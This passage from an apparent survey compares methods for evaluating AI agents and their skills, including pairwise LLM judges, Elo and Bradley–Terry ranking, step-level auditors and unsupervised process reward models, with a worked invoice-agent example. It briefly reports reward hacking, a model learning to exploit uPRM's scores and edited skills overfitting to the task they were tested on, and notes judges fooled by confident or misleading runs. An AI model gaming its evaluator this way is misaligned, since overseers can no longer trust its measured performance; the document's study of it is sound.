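Gao and colleagues tested SelfEvoSkill on 89 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies an expert-written skill for each task. The average score was 40.9% with no skill, 56.7% with the supplied skill and 73.9% with the revised one. The largest gain over the supplied skills was 38.5 points, in software engineering, where the agent had done worse with the supplied skills than with none. In finance and economics, the field closest to invoice work, revision did not raise the score. The agent scored 0 on five of the nine tasks there in all three conditions.

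Two ablations, tests that remove one part of a method, test where the gain comes from. Revision based on pairs of runs, one with the skill and one without, scored 64.0%, compared with 59.4% when both runs had the skill. The full method scored 73.0%, compared with 64.0% when it stopped after one round.

The better arm of the first ablation scores well below the full method, and the appendix doesn't explain why. Its 64.0% matches the single-round score in the second ablation, so both arms probably ran for only one round. If so, the benefit of the no-skill run over several rounds hasn't been measured. The two arms also differ by only 4.6 points, or about four of the 89 tasks. If every score were 0 or 1, the strongest possible result would be four tasks improving and none getting worse, which gives a $p$ of 0.125 on the sign test. The gain from repeated rounds is about eight tasks, which on the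 same assumption would be significant if no more than two tasks got worse.

After revision, 25 tasks still did not get a full score. The supplied skill had also scored 0 on at least 15 of them. The revised skill scored lower than the supplied one on at least six of the 25, so rollback did not prevent every harmful edit.

The earlier version attributes most failures to knowledge that leaves no visible trace in a run. Deleting a necessary library call from a skill soon causes an error message or a wrong number. Skills based on library calls or mathematical methods averaged 79.9%, while skills that taught the procedures of a particular field averaged 69.2%. These field-specific skills accounted for 77% of the tasks that still scored 0, but that is only two or three tasks more than their 65% share of all tasks would predict.

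The examples support the explanation better than these percentages do. In one task, the agent had to fix a security hole in a database program called Druid. The auditor could confirm that a patch existed and that the program compiled, but not that the patch stopped the attack. SelfEvoSkill removed the instructions on where to apply the fix, and the revised skill scored 0. Without any skill, the agent had solved the task in at least one of its two scored attempts, so the no-skill run in a pair may have been correct without the auditor recognising it. In a finance task, the checks confirmed only that the answer file contained a number.

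The headline scores also overstate what a user would get. They count the better of two results on each task, which for SelfEvoSkill come from two separately revised skills. Choosing the better result requires the benchmark's answer key. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task would score 75% by this method. All three conditions had the same advantage, so their order is probably right, but the invoice company would have to pick one of the two revised skills without knowing which was better. The equal budget covers only the scored attempts. Revising the skills took up to ten more runs per skill, or twenty per task, plus the audits and edits.

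Gao and colleagues also scored each skill on the task they had revised it for. Many edits copied details of that task into the skill, such as an exact header, the number of output rows or a corrected file name, so the scores don't show how the skills would do on other tasks. The paper compares SelfEvoSkill with other methods for revising skills, but not in a controlled experiment, so the comparison can't establish that SelfEvoSkill is better.

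### Effects that the pass rate misses

An agent can work quite differently in two runs and still receive the same score. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures such differences with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Its program sorts the steps of each run into reads, writes, searches, commands and reasoning, and divides the run into phases such as implementation and debugging. It then matches the phases of the two runs and, within each phase, the steps whose stated reasoning uses similar words. Wherever the matched actions differ, it records a divergence and tests it against rules for five kinds of influence.

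They applied the method to 49 tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempting each task once with the skill and once without. The pass rate stayed the same on 45 tasks, rose on three and fell on one, and the average rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Yet the program found 696 divergences and attached 522 labels to them.

| Kind of influence | Zhou and colleagues' rating | Labels per task |
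|---|---|---|
| The skill supplies a step the agent would omit | Helpful | 0.22 |
| The skill reminds the agent of an easily missed case | Helpful | 3.80 |
| The agent does extra work and reaches the same result | Neutral | 0.86 |
| The agent copies text from the skill that doesn't fit the project | Harmful | 3.76 |
| The agent adds material the task didn't request | Harmful | 2.02 |

The pass rate was unlikely to show these effects because on 37 of the tasks, which account for 415 of the labels, the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests without the skill. The pass rate also doesn't measure token use. With the skills, the agent used 1.91 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on average, although the median was only 1.09. On one task, it used 22 times as many to gain 14.3 points.

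The 522 labels do not prove 522 effects of the skills, because one divergence can receive several labels and nobody has checked the rules against human judgements. The program also runs an extra search for files that the agent wrote only with the skill, which produced 112 of the divergences, but it does not run one for files that the agent wrote only without the skill. Most importantly, each task has only one run in each condition, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for an unknown share of the differences. The rule for copied text is less affected by this variation, because the words must come from the skill and be absent from the run without it.

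The ratings also don't always match the results. On a task about defensive shell scripts, the program applied the copied-text label ten times, but the pass rate rose by 18.2 points. The pass rate fell on only one task, by 20 points, and the program applied no labels there. The skill for that task ended with a step to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there instead of continuing to test. A developer can use the labels to find passages worth reading, but adding them up wouldn't give a sensible score.

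The invoice company could measure the ordinary variation between runs by running the agent on each folder a third time, again without the skill. If the two runs without the skill differ from each other as much as they differ from the run with it, the differences are not evidence that the skill changed anything.

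## Asking a model which of two runs is better

Running the invoice agent with and without a skill gives the company two runs of each folder to compare. Checks on files and logs show which run is better for some pairs. But if both output files pass every check, and the agent pays a freight surcharge in one run and holds it in the other, the company needs an accountant or a substitute to judge which is better. The usual substitute is a language model that reads both runs and picks one.

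### A pairwise judgement, step by step

The judge needs the task, the two runs, the criteria and a fixed format for its answer. For a task involving a folder of invoices, the prompt would contain the instructions and source documents, then each run's output file and tool log under the neutral labels "A" and "B".

Raw logs are often too long for a judge model to compare. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shortens the runs of software agents before comparing them. It deletes the agent's reasoning but keeps its exact actions. It also keeps command outputs that contain errors in full and cuts the middle out of long file listings. A model summarises only the long outputs that these rules don't cover. The judge also sees a few counts, such as how many commands the agent ran after its last edit.

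The criteria should name things the judge can find in the run. When both runs failed, Wu and colleagues ask the judge which one got closer to the real bug, gathered more useful evidence and made more sensible edits. They tell it to ignore verbosity, confidence and style. In *Duel-Evolve*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead ask for the "most convincing" reasoning and answer when comparing solutions to mathematics problems. That wording is risky because a wrong solution can be convincing.

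Language models that act as judges often favour the run in a particular position. The standard remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and to count a win only if the judge picks the same run both times.

| Answer with the skill run as A | Answer with the skill run as B | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | The skill run wins |
| B | A | The run without the skill wins |
| A | A | No winner: the judge chose the same position twice |
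| B | B | No winner, for the same reason |
| "Same" in either order | Any | No winner |

Suppose that the judge picks the run shown first in 30% of calls, regardless of quality, and otherwise picks the better run 80% of the time. A single call in random order is then right 71% of the time. If the company instead makes two independent calls, one in each order, both pick the better run in 48% of pairs, both pick the worse run in 6%, and they disagree in 46%. When they agree, they are right 89% of the time. This method takes twice as many calls and leaves nearly half of the pairs undecided. The 89% is also optimistic, because a misleading closing message may fool the judge in both orders.

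Karlekar and colleagues follow the strict rule and discard every pair without a consistent winner. Wu and colleagues ask the model about each pair only once, showing the two runs in random order. Over many pairs, this keeps position bias from favouring either side, but any single verdict may still be due to the order alone.

A judge should also be able to answer that the runs are about equally good, and the company then has to decide how to count these ties. With the earlier result of 9 wins, 3 losses and 28 ties, the skill's win rate is 75% if the company ignores ties and 57.5% if it counts each as half a win. The lower figure better reflects how much difference the company would notice.

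### When comparing is easier than scoring

A judge that compares two runs only has to find the difference that matters and doesn't need a fixed standard. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) measured how much this helps on a simulated lunar lander. Two models judged 2,046 text descriptions of what the lander did from some moment until the end of its attempt. The simulator's reward determined the correct answer for each pair. In the results below, ties count as half right, so guessing would score 50%.

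| Judge | Scoring each description from 0 to 10 | Comparing two descriptions | Ranking a whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 65.7% |

Scoring did badly partly because the scores bunched together. Flash gave a 9 to 731 descriptions and a 0 to 274, so half of the pairs it scored were tied. Flash was the stronger model and ranked more accurately than Flash-Lite, but it scored less accurately.

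The simulator's reward is an imperfect answer key, which may make comparison look less accurate than it is. When only one of the two landers crashed, both models ranked the pair correctly every time. When one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time, their choices matched the reward in only 62–66% of pairs. But 76% of the landers that ran out of time had already settled on both legs and stopped moving. The simulator withheld the landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, a rule that the judges' instructions didn't mention.

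Comparison stops helping when two runs are almost equally good. In Yu's test, accuracy on such pairs was close to chance in every format. These mistakes often do little damage because the run wrongly chosen is nearly as good as the other. When Yu trained a lander on comparisons, flipping about 25% of them at random reduced its final return (the total reward it collected) from 262 to 70. When a similar share were wrong but the errors were mostly on near-ties, the return was 258.

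A comparison also doesn't show how much better one run is than the other. In Yu's example, one option always pays 0, and the other is a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise. The gamble wins 90% of comparisons, although its average payoff is −1.1. An invoice skill could likewise win 90% of comparisons and still be worse on average if it gave clearer reasons for holds in nine folders but paid a fraudulent invoice in the tenth. The company should therefore read the runs that the skill lost instead of relying on the win rate alone.

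### Turning wins into scores

A count of wins is enough to compare two versions of a harness. With several versions, or several runs of one folder, the developer has to combine many verdicts into one ranking. The Copeland method ranks each candidate by how many of the others it beats. Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SERL*, illustrate it with four responses to one prompt:

| Response | Beats | Win rate |
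|---|---|---|
| G1 | G2, G3 | 2/3 |
| G2 | G3, G4 | 2/3 |
| G3 | G4 | 1/3 |
| G4 | G1 | 1/3 |

The verdicts contain a cycle, since G1 beats G2, G2 beats G4, and G4 beats G1. The method still produces a ranking, with G1 and G2 tied at the top even though G1 won their direct comparison.

Copeland counts are less fair when candidates face different opponents, because a win over a weak run counts as much as a win over a strong one. The Bradley–Terry model, familiar from preference-based reinforcement learning, corrects for this. With one score $\theta_i$ for each candidate $i$, the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is

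$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

A program finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that corresponds to a win rate $p$:

$$\theta_i - \theta_j = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A 75% win rate therefore corresponds to a gap of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The model can also predict results for pairs that were never compared. If version A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the gaps add up to $\ln 9$, so A should beat C 90% of the time. In Ou and colleagues' example, the top two responses won three of their four comparisons with the bottom two, and the fitted gap between the two groups is exactly $\ln 3$. The model cannot represent the cycle, so it treats G4's win over G1 as noise. If one candidate wins every comparison, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so developers usually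 add a term that pulls all scores toward zero.

The Elo system, familiar from chess, uses the same kind of curve but updates the ratings after every comparison. If $R$ is a candidate's rating and $R_{\text{opp}}$ its opponent's, the new rating is

$$R' = R + k(S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}.$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the expected result, and $k$ sets how much the ratings change. Suppose two versions of the invoice agent both start at 1600, with $k = 32$. The expected result is 0.5, so the winner of one comparison rises by $32 \times 0.5 = 16$ points to 1616, and the loser falls to 1584. If the same version wins again, its expected result was $1/(1 + 10^{-32/400})$, or about 0.546. It gains less this time because its rating was already higher than the other version's. The gain is $32 \times 0.454$, or about 14.5 points,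 which brings it to about 1631.

The same 40 verdicts can give different Elo ratings if they are processed in a different order. This is acceptable when new verdicts keep arriving, but if all the verdicts are already stored, it is better to fit the Bradley–Terry model to the whole set.

Comparing every pair of $n$ runs takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which grows quickly with $n$. For eight runs, Wu and colleagues cut the number from 28 to 20 by mostly pairing runs with similar records, as Swiss-system chess tournaments do with players.

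### Searching for better answers with comparisons alone

Duel-Evolve puts these scores to work in a search. One language model writes candidate solutions to a problem, compares them, and writes new ones based on the winners. The system fits a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model, which starts from the assumption that scores lie near zero. With $c = 1$ when $i$ won and $c = -1$ when $j$ won, it looks for the scores that maximise

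$$\sum_{(i,j,c)} \log \sigma\big(c(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big) - \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_0^2}.$$

Duel-Evolve also estimates how uncertain each score is and uses this to choose the next comparisons. The ideal procedure, double Thompson sampling, would choose each member of a pair with the probability that it is the best candidate. Duel-Evolve approximates this by drawing a random plausible score for every candidate and pairing those with the highest draws. A candidate can get a high draw because it has won often, or because it is new and its score is still uncertain. Duel-Evolve stops comparing candidates that are almost certainly worse than the leader. It then shows the model several strong candidates with their scores and asks for improved versions.

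Karlekar and colleagues tested the method on 150 multiple-choice problems from MathBench, using the small model Gemma 3 4B. Accuracy rose from 57% to 90% within ten rounds and reached 94% by round 64. The method beat the best alternative by 20 points according to the paper's abstract and 22 according to its results. Using the same kind of comparison to pick the best of several independent solutions did about as well as taking the most common answer, so most of the improvement seems to come from rewriting good candidates rather than from selection alone.

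Duel-Evolve, using a larger Gemma model, solved 37.4% of 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. That was over 12 percentage points more than two other methods that improve solutions over many rounds. Both the writer and the judge saw results from one to four public tests per problem, so the experiment did use some outside evidence. Karlekar and colleagues extrapolated the final result of one competing method, GEPA, because it was too slow to run in full.

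Both tests involve single answers, and the search improves one answer at a time and does not change the harness. For the invoice agent, every new candidate would be another complete run through the folder. Karlekar and colleagues also warn that the method amplifies any consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for confidence over correctness.

### Training a model on its own comparisons

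SERL (Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning) uses comparisons to change the model's weights. The model writes four responses to a prompt and judges each pair four times, twice in each order. A response's reward is its share of wins, adjusted to discourage long answers. The model also earns a reward when its verdict agrees with the overall ranking from all the verdicts.

With this training, Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of answers to general questions, rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. Most of the gain depended on the order swap. When Ou and colleagues removed it, the judge came to prefer whichever response appeared second, and the win rate reached only 54.0%. Another model decides the wins on AlpacaEval, so the experiment shows that this model preferred the new answers, not that they were more often correct. The reward for judging doesn't measure correctness either,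 because a judge that always preferred the more confident response would be perfectly consistent.

Wu and colleagues' method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, applies self-judgement to whole runs of software agents. During ordinary training, the agent attempts each task eight times and tests decide which attempts pass. If all eight fail, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the model compares the failed attempts, and a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to these comparisons, with stronger preferences counting for more. Failed attempts then receive rewards between −0.15 and 0.15, while passing attempts still receive 1.

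| Model and training length | SWE-bench Verified, tests only | SWE-bench Verified, with self-judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

Random rewards of the same size left accuracy at 30.9%, so the content of the comparisons probably mattered. The extra judging added about 20% to training time, but training longer without it didn't produce the same gain. The gains are small, and the reported standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.7 points cover only repeated evaluations of a trained model, so they don't measure how much the result would change if Wu and colleagues repeated the training.

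The judge also had help that a company without an answer key couldn't provide. It saw a correct patch for every task, and tests had already separated passing runs from failing ones. Even so, its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues had Kimi rejudge 200 of the comparisons. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was generally about 0.6 to 0.7 and declined somewhat later in training. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each possible answer, then averages the results. A judge that chose "A" or "B" at random would score about 0.5. Because Kimi can also be wrong, the figure doesn't measure the judge's accuracy.

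### Teaching a requirement that the reward left out

Comparisons are most useful when a developer can describe a requirement but hasn't put it into the reward. Yu created such a case by requiring the lunar lander to finish on the left half of its pad. The simulator's hand-written reward doesn't depend on which half the lander finishes on, but Yu stated the requirement in the instructions to the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

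In training, each group of eight attempts started from the same state. Every 20 steps, the judge took the attempts still running and ranked descriptions of what each did from that point on. An attempt's rank determined the credit for its actions in the next 20 steps. If it ranked above five of the other seven attempts and below two, those actions earned $(5-2)/7$, or about 0.43. Yu calls this ordinal credit assignment because it uses only the order of the attempts.

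| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, among attempts that didn't crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True objective, as a numerical reward | 71% | 5% | 67% |
| Error-free comparisons | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| LLM judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| LLM judge, revised descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

With the first descriptions, the landers crashed on every attempt in all five training runs. Yu had tested the judge beforehand, and it had preferred a landing on the left to one on the right in 98% of pairs. But an untrained lander almost always crashes, so the judge was mostly comparing one crash with another. The descriptions didn't include speed or leg contact, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

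The revised descriptions added those facts. The judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes rose only from 74% to 78%, and on nearly equal crashes it stayed close to chance, at 53%. That was enough for the landers to learn the new requirement in all five runs, but they became worse at landing. Only 27% of attempts landed, and 43% ran out of time. The landing rate also varied widely between training runs.

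The 99% figure is therefore easy to misread. If landings were as likely to be on the left as other attempts that didn't crash, the lander trained with the judge met the whole goal in about 27% of attempts. The same assumption gives about 42% for the lander trained on the hand-written reward, which ignored the left-side requirement, and about 74% for the one trained on error-free comparisons. The judge did teach that requirement, but its lander was probably worse at the complete task than the one trained on the hand-written reward. Yu had planned to extend the experiment only if at least 80% of attempts landed, and stopped when fewer did.

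The invoice company could repeat the mistake in Yu's first test. A judge that can easily distinguish a perfect reconciliation from a terrible one may be useless if most real pairs contain two flawed ones. The company should test the judge on pairs its agent actually produces, and check that the summaries contain the facts that distinguish the two runs, such as the quantities on the delivery notes.

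### Long runs, and winners that are still wrong

The lander descriptions were short, but an agent's run can fill many pages. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (April 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested judges on Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs. It covers planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and tasks for which the available tools are irrelevant or missing. Wang and colleagues showed each pair to the judge in both orders and averaged the results.

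The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 scored 84.8% on unsafe requests but only 45.8% on the harder planning tasks with several user turns. Comparing runs had no clear advantage over scoring them individually here. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that scored each run separately averaged 69.2%, although smaller reward models did worse. Some judges favored runs that made needless tool calls or repeated a call that had just failed. Others preferred a run that carried out the user's original plan even though the user had changed it.

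The judges' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than chance. The fall was steepest for pairwise judges, probably because they have to read two runs at once. The exact threshold deserves little weight because probably few pairs exceed 32,000 tokens. The longest single run in the benchmark has 29,622, so only pairs with an unusually large combined length can pass that mark. Long runs may also come from harder tasks, which could explain part of the fall. Most of the judges date from 2025, and newer models may handle long inputs better.

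The labels are another source of uncertainty, because a panel of language models produced them. Two people judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well with each other, but their agreement doesn't measure how often the panel was right.

Shortening the runs gives the judge less to read, but it can also remove evidence needed for the comparison. If a summary cuts the middle out of a long delivery note, the judge may never see that 40 chairs were missing.

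Even a perfect judge can pick a wrong run, because both runs may be wrong. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, the judge compared only runs that had failed their tests, so every winner was a failed run. Suppose the invoice agent gets half of the 40 folders wrong, and a perfect judge picks the better of two runs for each folder. If the agent fails on the same 20 folders every time, the judge will pick 20 wrong files. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, both runs will fail on about 10 folders, so the judge will pick about 10 wrong files.

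## Having a model audit a single run

The better of two runs may still be wrong. To decide whether a run is good enough to act on, an auditor has to judge it by itself against the task's requirements. The auditor can also identify the step where the run went wrong, so the developer knows what to fix.

The developer has to decide whether the auditor reads the whole record, a summary or only the result, and whether it may use tools to inspect files. The auditor can judge with or without a rubric, and return one verdict for the whole run or a label for every step.

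### What the auditor reads

Much of the evidence on what to show an auditor comes from agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. For *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 296 runs, about half in English and half in Chinese, and tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduced them. They scored the model with F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted runs that succeeded) and recall (the share of successful runs that the model accepted). F1 was 0.78 for English and 0.70 for Chinese when the model saw only the final state, and 0.87 and 0.82 when it saw every screenshot and action.

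Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain part of this gap in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Some judges relied so heavily on the last screenshot that they missed tasks the agent had completed earlier in the run. An auditor that sees only the invoice agent's output file has a different problem, because the file may look perfect even though the agent never opened the delivery notes.

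More material doesn't always help, though. At roughly equal cost, a GPT-5-mini judge was right 91.2% of the time with 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution, but only 86.6% with 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth. An invoice auditor would probably also find a few legible documents more useful than a compressed version of everything.

The auditor may not need the agent's own reasoning either. When the same judge was given three screenshots, adding the reasoning raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%. With 48 screenshots and no reasoning, it reached 90.8%. If the record contains enough direct evidence, a developer can therefore leave out the agent's explanations, which may be wrong.

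Some results don't appear in the record. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all their GPT-5-mini judges got certain cases wrong, and they attribute seven of those cases to changes that weren't visible in the screenshots. They suggest having judges operate the app themselves to collect evidence. An invoice auditor with tools could open a delivery note the agent had skipped and recalculate the payment. It should have read-only access to a copy of the folder, so that it can't change the files it is checking.

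### A rubric that requires observations

A rubric can limit what the auditor accepts as evidence. The one below, for the invoice agent, requires each verdict to cite something in the documents, the tool log or the output file, and it excludes claims by the agent.

| Criterion | Observation the auditor must cite | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checked delivery before approving an invoice | The log entry where it opened the delivery note, and the quantity on the note | "I checked all the delivery notes" |
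| The payment covers only delivered goods | The delivered quantity, the price on the purchase order and the amount in the output file | "All totals agree" |
| The agent deducted each credit note once | The credit note's number and the output line with the deduction | "Credits have been applied" |
| Every hold has a valid reason | The reason in the output file and the document that supports it | A plausible reason with no supporting document |
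| The agent changed no other files | A comparison of the folder before and after the run | "No other files were modified" |

For each criterion, the auditor answers *pass*, *fail* or *no evidence*. One *fail* rejects the run, and *no evidence* sends it to a person. If a scanned page is illegible, for example, the auditor can answer *no evidence* instead of guessing. A program can confirm that each log entry the auditor cites exists and contains the quoted words, but not that those words justify the verdict.

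Research on agents gives mixed support for detailed criteria. One method Wang and colleagues tested has a model split each task into sub-goals and check them separately. With all five models they tried, this was less accurate (78.1–83.7%) than a simple judge with one general prompt (84.9–90.9%). Beechey and colleagues got their best English result, an F1 of 0.91, by marking on each screenshot where the agent had tapped. When they also asked the judge to infer each action's purpose and summarise its effect, F1 was 0.89. The invoice company should therefore test its rubric against a plain prompt, especially for false passes, which Quinn and colleagues designed their rubrics to reduce.

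### Rubrics reused across tasks

Writing a new rubric for every task takes a lot of work, and the criteria may conflict between tasks. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a shared collection of rubrics and updates it while training a search agent, which answers questions by looking up several pieces of information. The usual training reward depends on the final answer, so the agent learns nothing from a question when its attempts are all right or all wrong.

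When the results differ, ARBOR gives a language model the best attempt alongside the worst, and the best alongside the runner-up. The model writes draft rubrics that describe the differences in search behaviour. The drafts then go through a cycle:

1. **Admission.** A draft enters a waiting pool only if its scores vary between attempts and correlate with the correctness of the answers.
2. **Consolidation.** When enough drafts have accumulated (eight worked best), a model turns recurring patterns into general rubrics and skips those the collection already covers.
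3. **Retirement.** The system deletes a rubric if its scores repeatedly fail to separate attempts, or if they stop correlating with correctness.

Two of the general rubrics are active at a time. A model compares pairs of attempts on each rubric, and the results slightly raise or lower the attempts' rewards. One frequently used rubric is whether the agent stops searching once it has enough consistent evidence.

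An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 61.1% accuracy on four question sets when trained with ARBOR, up from 56.9% with ordinary training. Discarding each rubric after one use lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. The share of groups in which every attempt had the same reward fell from 40.7% to 23.4%, but this is weaker evidence, because random scores would also break ties. The same language model wrote the rubrics, compared the attempts and graded the final answers, which might have inflated the accuracy gain. However, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference also rose, from 46.9% to 48.9%.

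ARBOR needs an answer key. It uses known answers to choose the attempts, admit drafts and retire rubrics, and it compares attempts instead of auditing each one on its own. The invoice company could borrow the cycle if it had some trusted cases to replace the known answers, but it should be more careful about retiring rubrics. A criterion that checks whether the agent gives a reason for a hold no longer helps to rank runs once the agent always gives one, but it can still catch a later version that stops giving reasons.

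### Labelling each step

A single verdict on a 60-step run gives the developer little help in fixing it. A step-level auditor labels each step and explains any error it finds. It may read the finished run, or it may work during the run and see only the steps taken so far. An auditor that works during the run can stop the agent before it makes, for example, a bad payment, but it can mistake a sensible intermediate step for an error because it can't see what the agent does next.

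Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) built *Counsel*, a dataset of human ratings of such critiques. Agents attempted customer service tasks in a simulated shop and data analysis tasks that required code. Three open-weight judge configurations then examined every step, seeing only what the agent had seen by then. Experienced data scientists reviewed each flagged step with the whole run in view. They rated the critique as correct, correct about the location but badly reasoned, or a false alarm. Even with the judges' flags, they took 20 to 30 minutes to review a run.

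The reviewers agreed with the best judge about the location of an error roughly 88% of the time, but accepted its reasoning only about 65% of the time. If both figures are shares of all flags, about a quarter of the correctly placed flags had a poor explanation. A developer who looks at the flagged step will usually find a real problem, but a loop that automatically edits the harness based on the explanation will more often fix the wrong thing. For example, the judge might correctly flag a payment for 100 chairs but attribute the error to a missed credit note when the agent had misread the delivery quantity.

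Counsel provides little evidence about the errors that judges miss. The reviewers saw only runs in which at least one judge had flagged a step, and they didn't search the unflagged steps for errors. An auditor that flagged only the most obvious mistakes would do very well on this measure.

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a system that trains agents on tasks it generates itself, uses an auditor that reads the finished run and its overall score, then labels all the steps GOOD or BAD at once. If the score is positive, a step is GOOD if it contributed to the solution. If the score is zero or negative, a step is GOOD only if it corrected or reduced an error. So opening the right delivery note counts as BAD if the agent later ignores its contents. And if a failed run is wrongly scored as a pass, the auditor judges every step by the wrong standard.

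The labels still helped in training. A 14-billion-parameter model averaged a 57.4% success rate on two tool-use benchmarks when trained with outcome rewards only, 53.0% with step labels only and 62.0% with both. Step labels alone did slightly better than outcome rewards on one benchmark and much worse on the other, so they are safer as a supplement to outcome rewards.

### Finding the first wrong step from probabilities

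The probabilities behind a model's label show how close the model came to giving the opposite label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem. A process reward model scores each step. Training one normally requires human labels for the steps, or at least a set of correct final answers, but the paper's method, uPRM, uses neither.

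Suppose a solution has $T$ steps and the first error might be at step $j$. The method writes a plus sign after every step before $j$ and a minus sign after step $j$. It then measures how probable a language model finds these signs. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$, rescaled to add up to 1, the score is

$$S(j) = \mathbb{1}[j \le T]\,\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

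The indicator $\mathbb{1}[j \le T]$ is 1 if the solution contains an error. When $j = T+1$, every step is correct, so only the plus signs count. The method doesn't score anything after the first error, because it is often unclear whether a step that builds on a mistake is itself correct.

For example, suppose an agent reads an invoice for 100 chairs, reads a delivery note for 60, and approves payment for 100. Suppose also that the model's probabilities of a plus sign after these three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

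| Possible first error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 | 0.180 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.504 |
| No error | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.216 |

The score is the logarithm of the last column, so step 3 scores highest.

Gadetsky and colleagues then place several labelled solutions one after another in the same prompt. The model judges each solution after seeing the earlier ones with their proposed labels, which serve as examples. For $N$ solutions, the joint score is the average

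$$S(j_1,\dots,j_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[j_n \le T_n]\,\log p_{n,j_n}^- + \sum_{t<j_n}\log p_{n,t}^+\Big).$$

Here $p_{n,t}^+$ and $p_{n,t}^-$ depend on everything earlier in the prompt, so the score can be very high when every solution has the same label, whether or not the labels are right. In that case the model is partly continuing the pattern of repeated labels, and the method includes a correction for this.

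Joint scoring happens only during training. The system trains an adapted copy of the model to propose error positions with high joint scores, and a term in the training objective keeps the copy from settling too early on one answer. Once trained, the copy audits one solution at a time.

The main test was ProcessBench, where people have marked the first wrong step in each solution. F1 here combines accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

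| Problem set | Same model, scoring each solution alone | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

Gadetsky and colleagues credit joint scoring for these gains, but only uPRM had extra training, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. uPRM still did poorly at locating errors on the harder sets, but it was about as good as nine supervised models at picking one of eight answers, with an average accuracy of 60.1% against their 60.0–60.8%. With scores this close, that test hardly distinguishes good auditors from mediocre ones.

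One small mathematics model scored about 4 points higher when trained with uPRM as the reward than when rewarded by checking its final answers. A different model eventually learned to exploit uPRM's scores.

None of these tests involved agents, and the method may transfer poorly to them. A mathematics solution usually contains everything needed to check it, but an invoice run may omit the decisive fact. If the agent never opened the delivery note, approving payment for 100 chairs looks reasonable, and the model will probably give that step a high chance of being correct.

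### How often auditors are right

MobileJudgeBench, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, is the broadest test of single-run audits among these sources. It contains 931 runs by four agents in 68 Android apps, and 53% of the runs succeeded. Two to four people judged each run and discussed any disagreements. Wang and colleagues tested 30 judges, pairing each of six setups with each of five models. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, and the most accurate was the simple judge running on Gemini 3 Flash.

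That is close to the limit of what the labels can measure. Pairs of human judges agreed on only 88.4% of the verdicts before discussing their disagreements. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but labels this uncertain can't show much further improvement.

The best results for *Darwin Mobile Agent* are similar, with an F1 of 0.91 in English and 0.85 in Chinese. The two scores come from different configurations. For each language, Beechey and colleagues chose the best of nine configurations on the same runs they used to report its score, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

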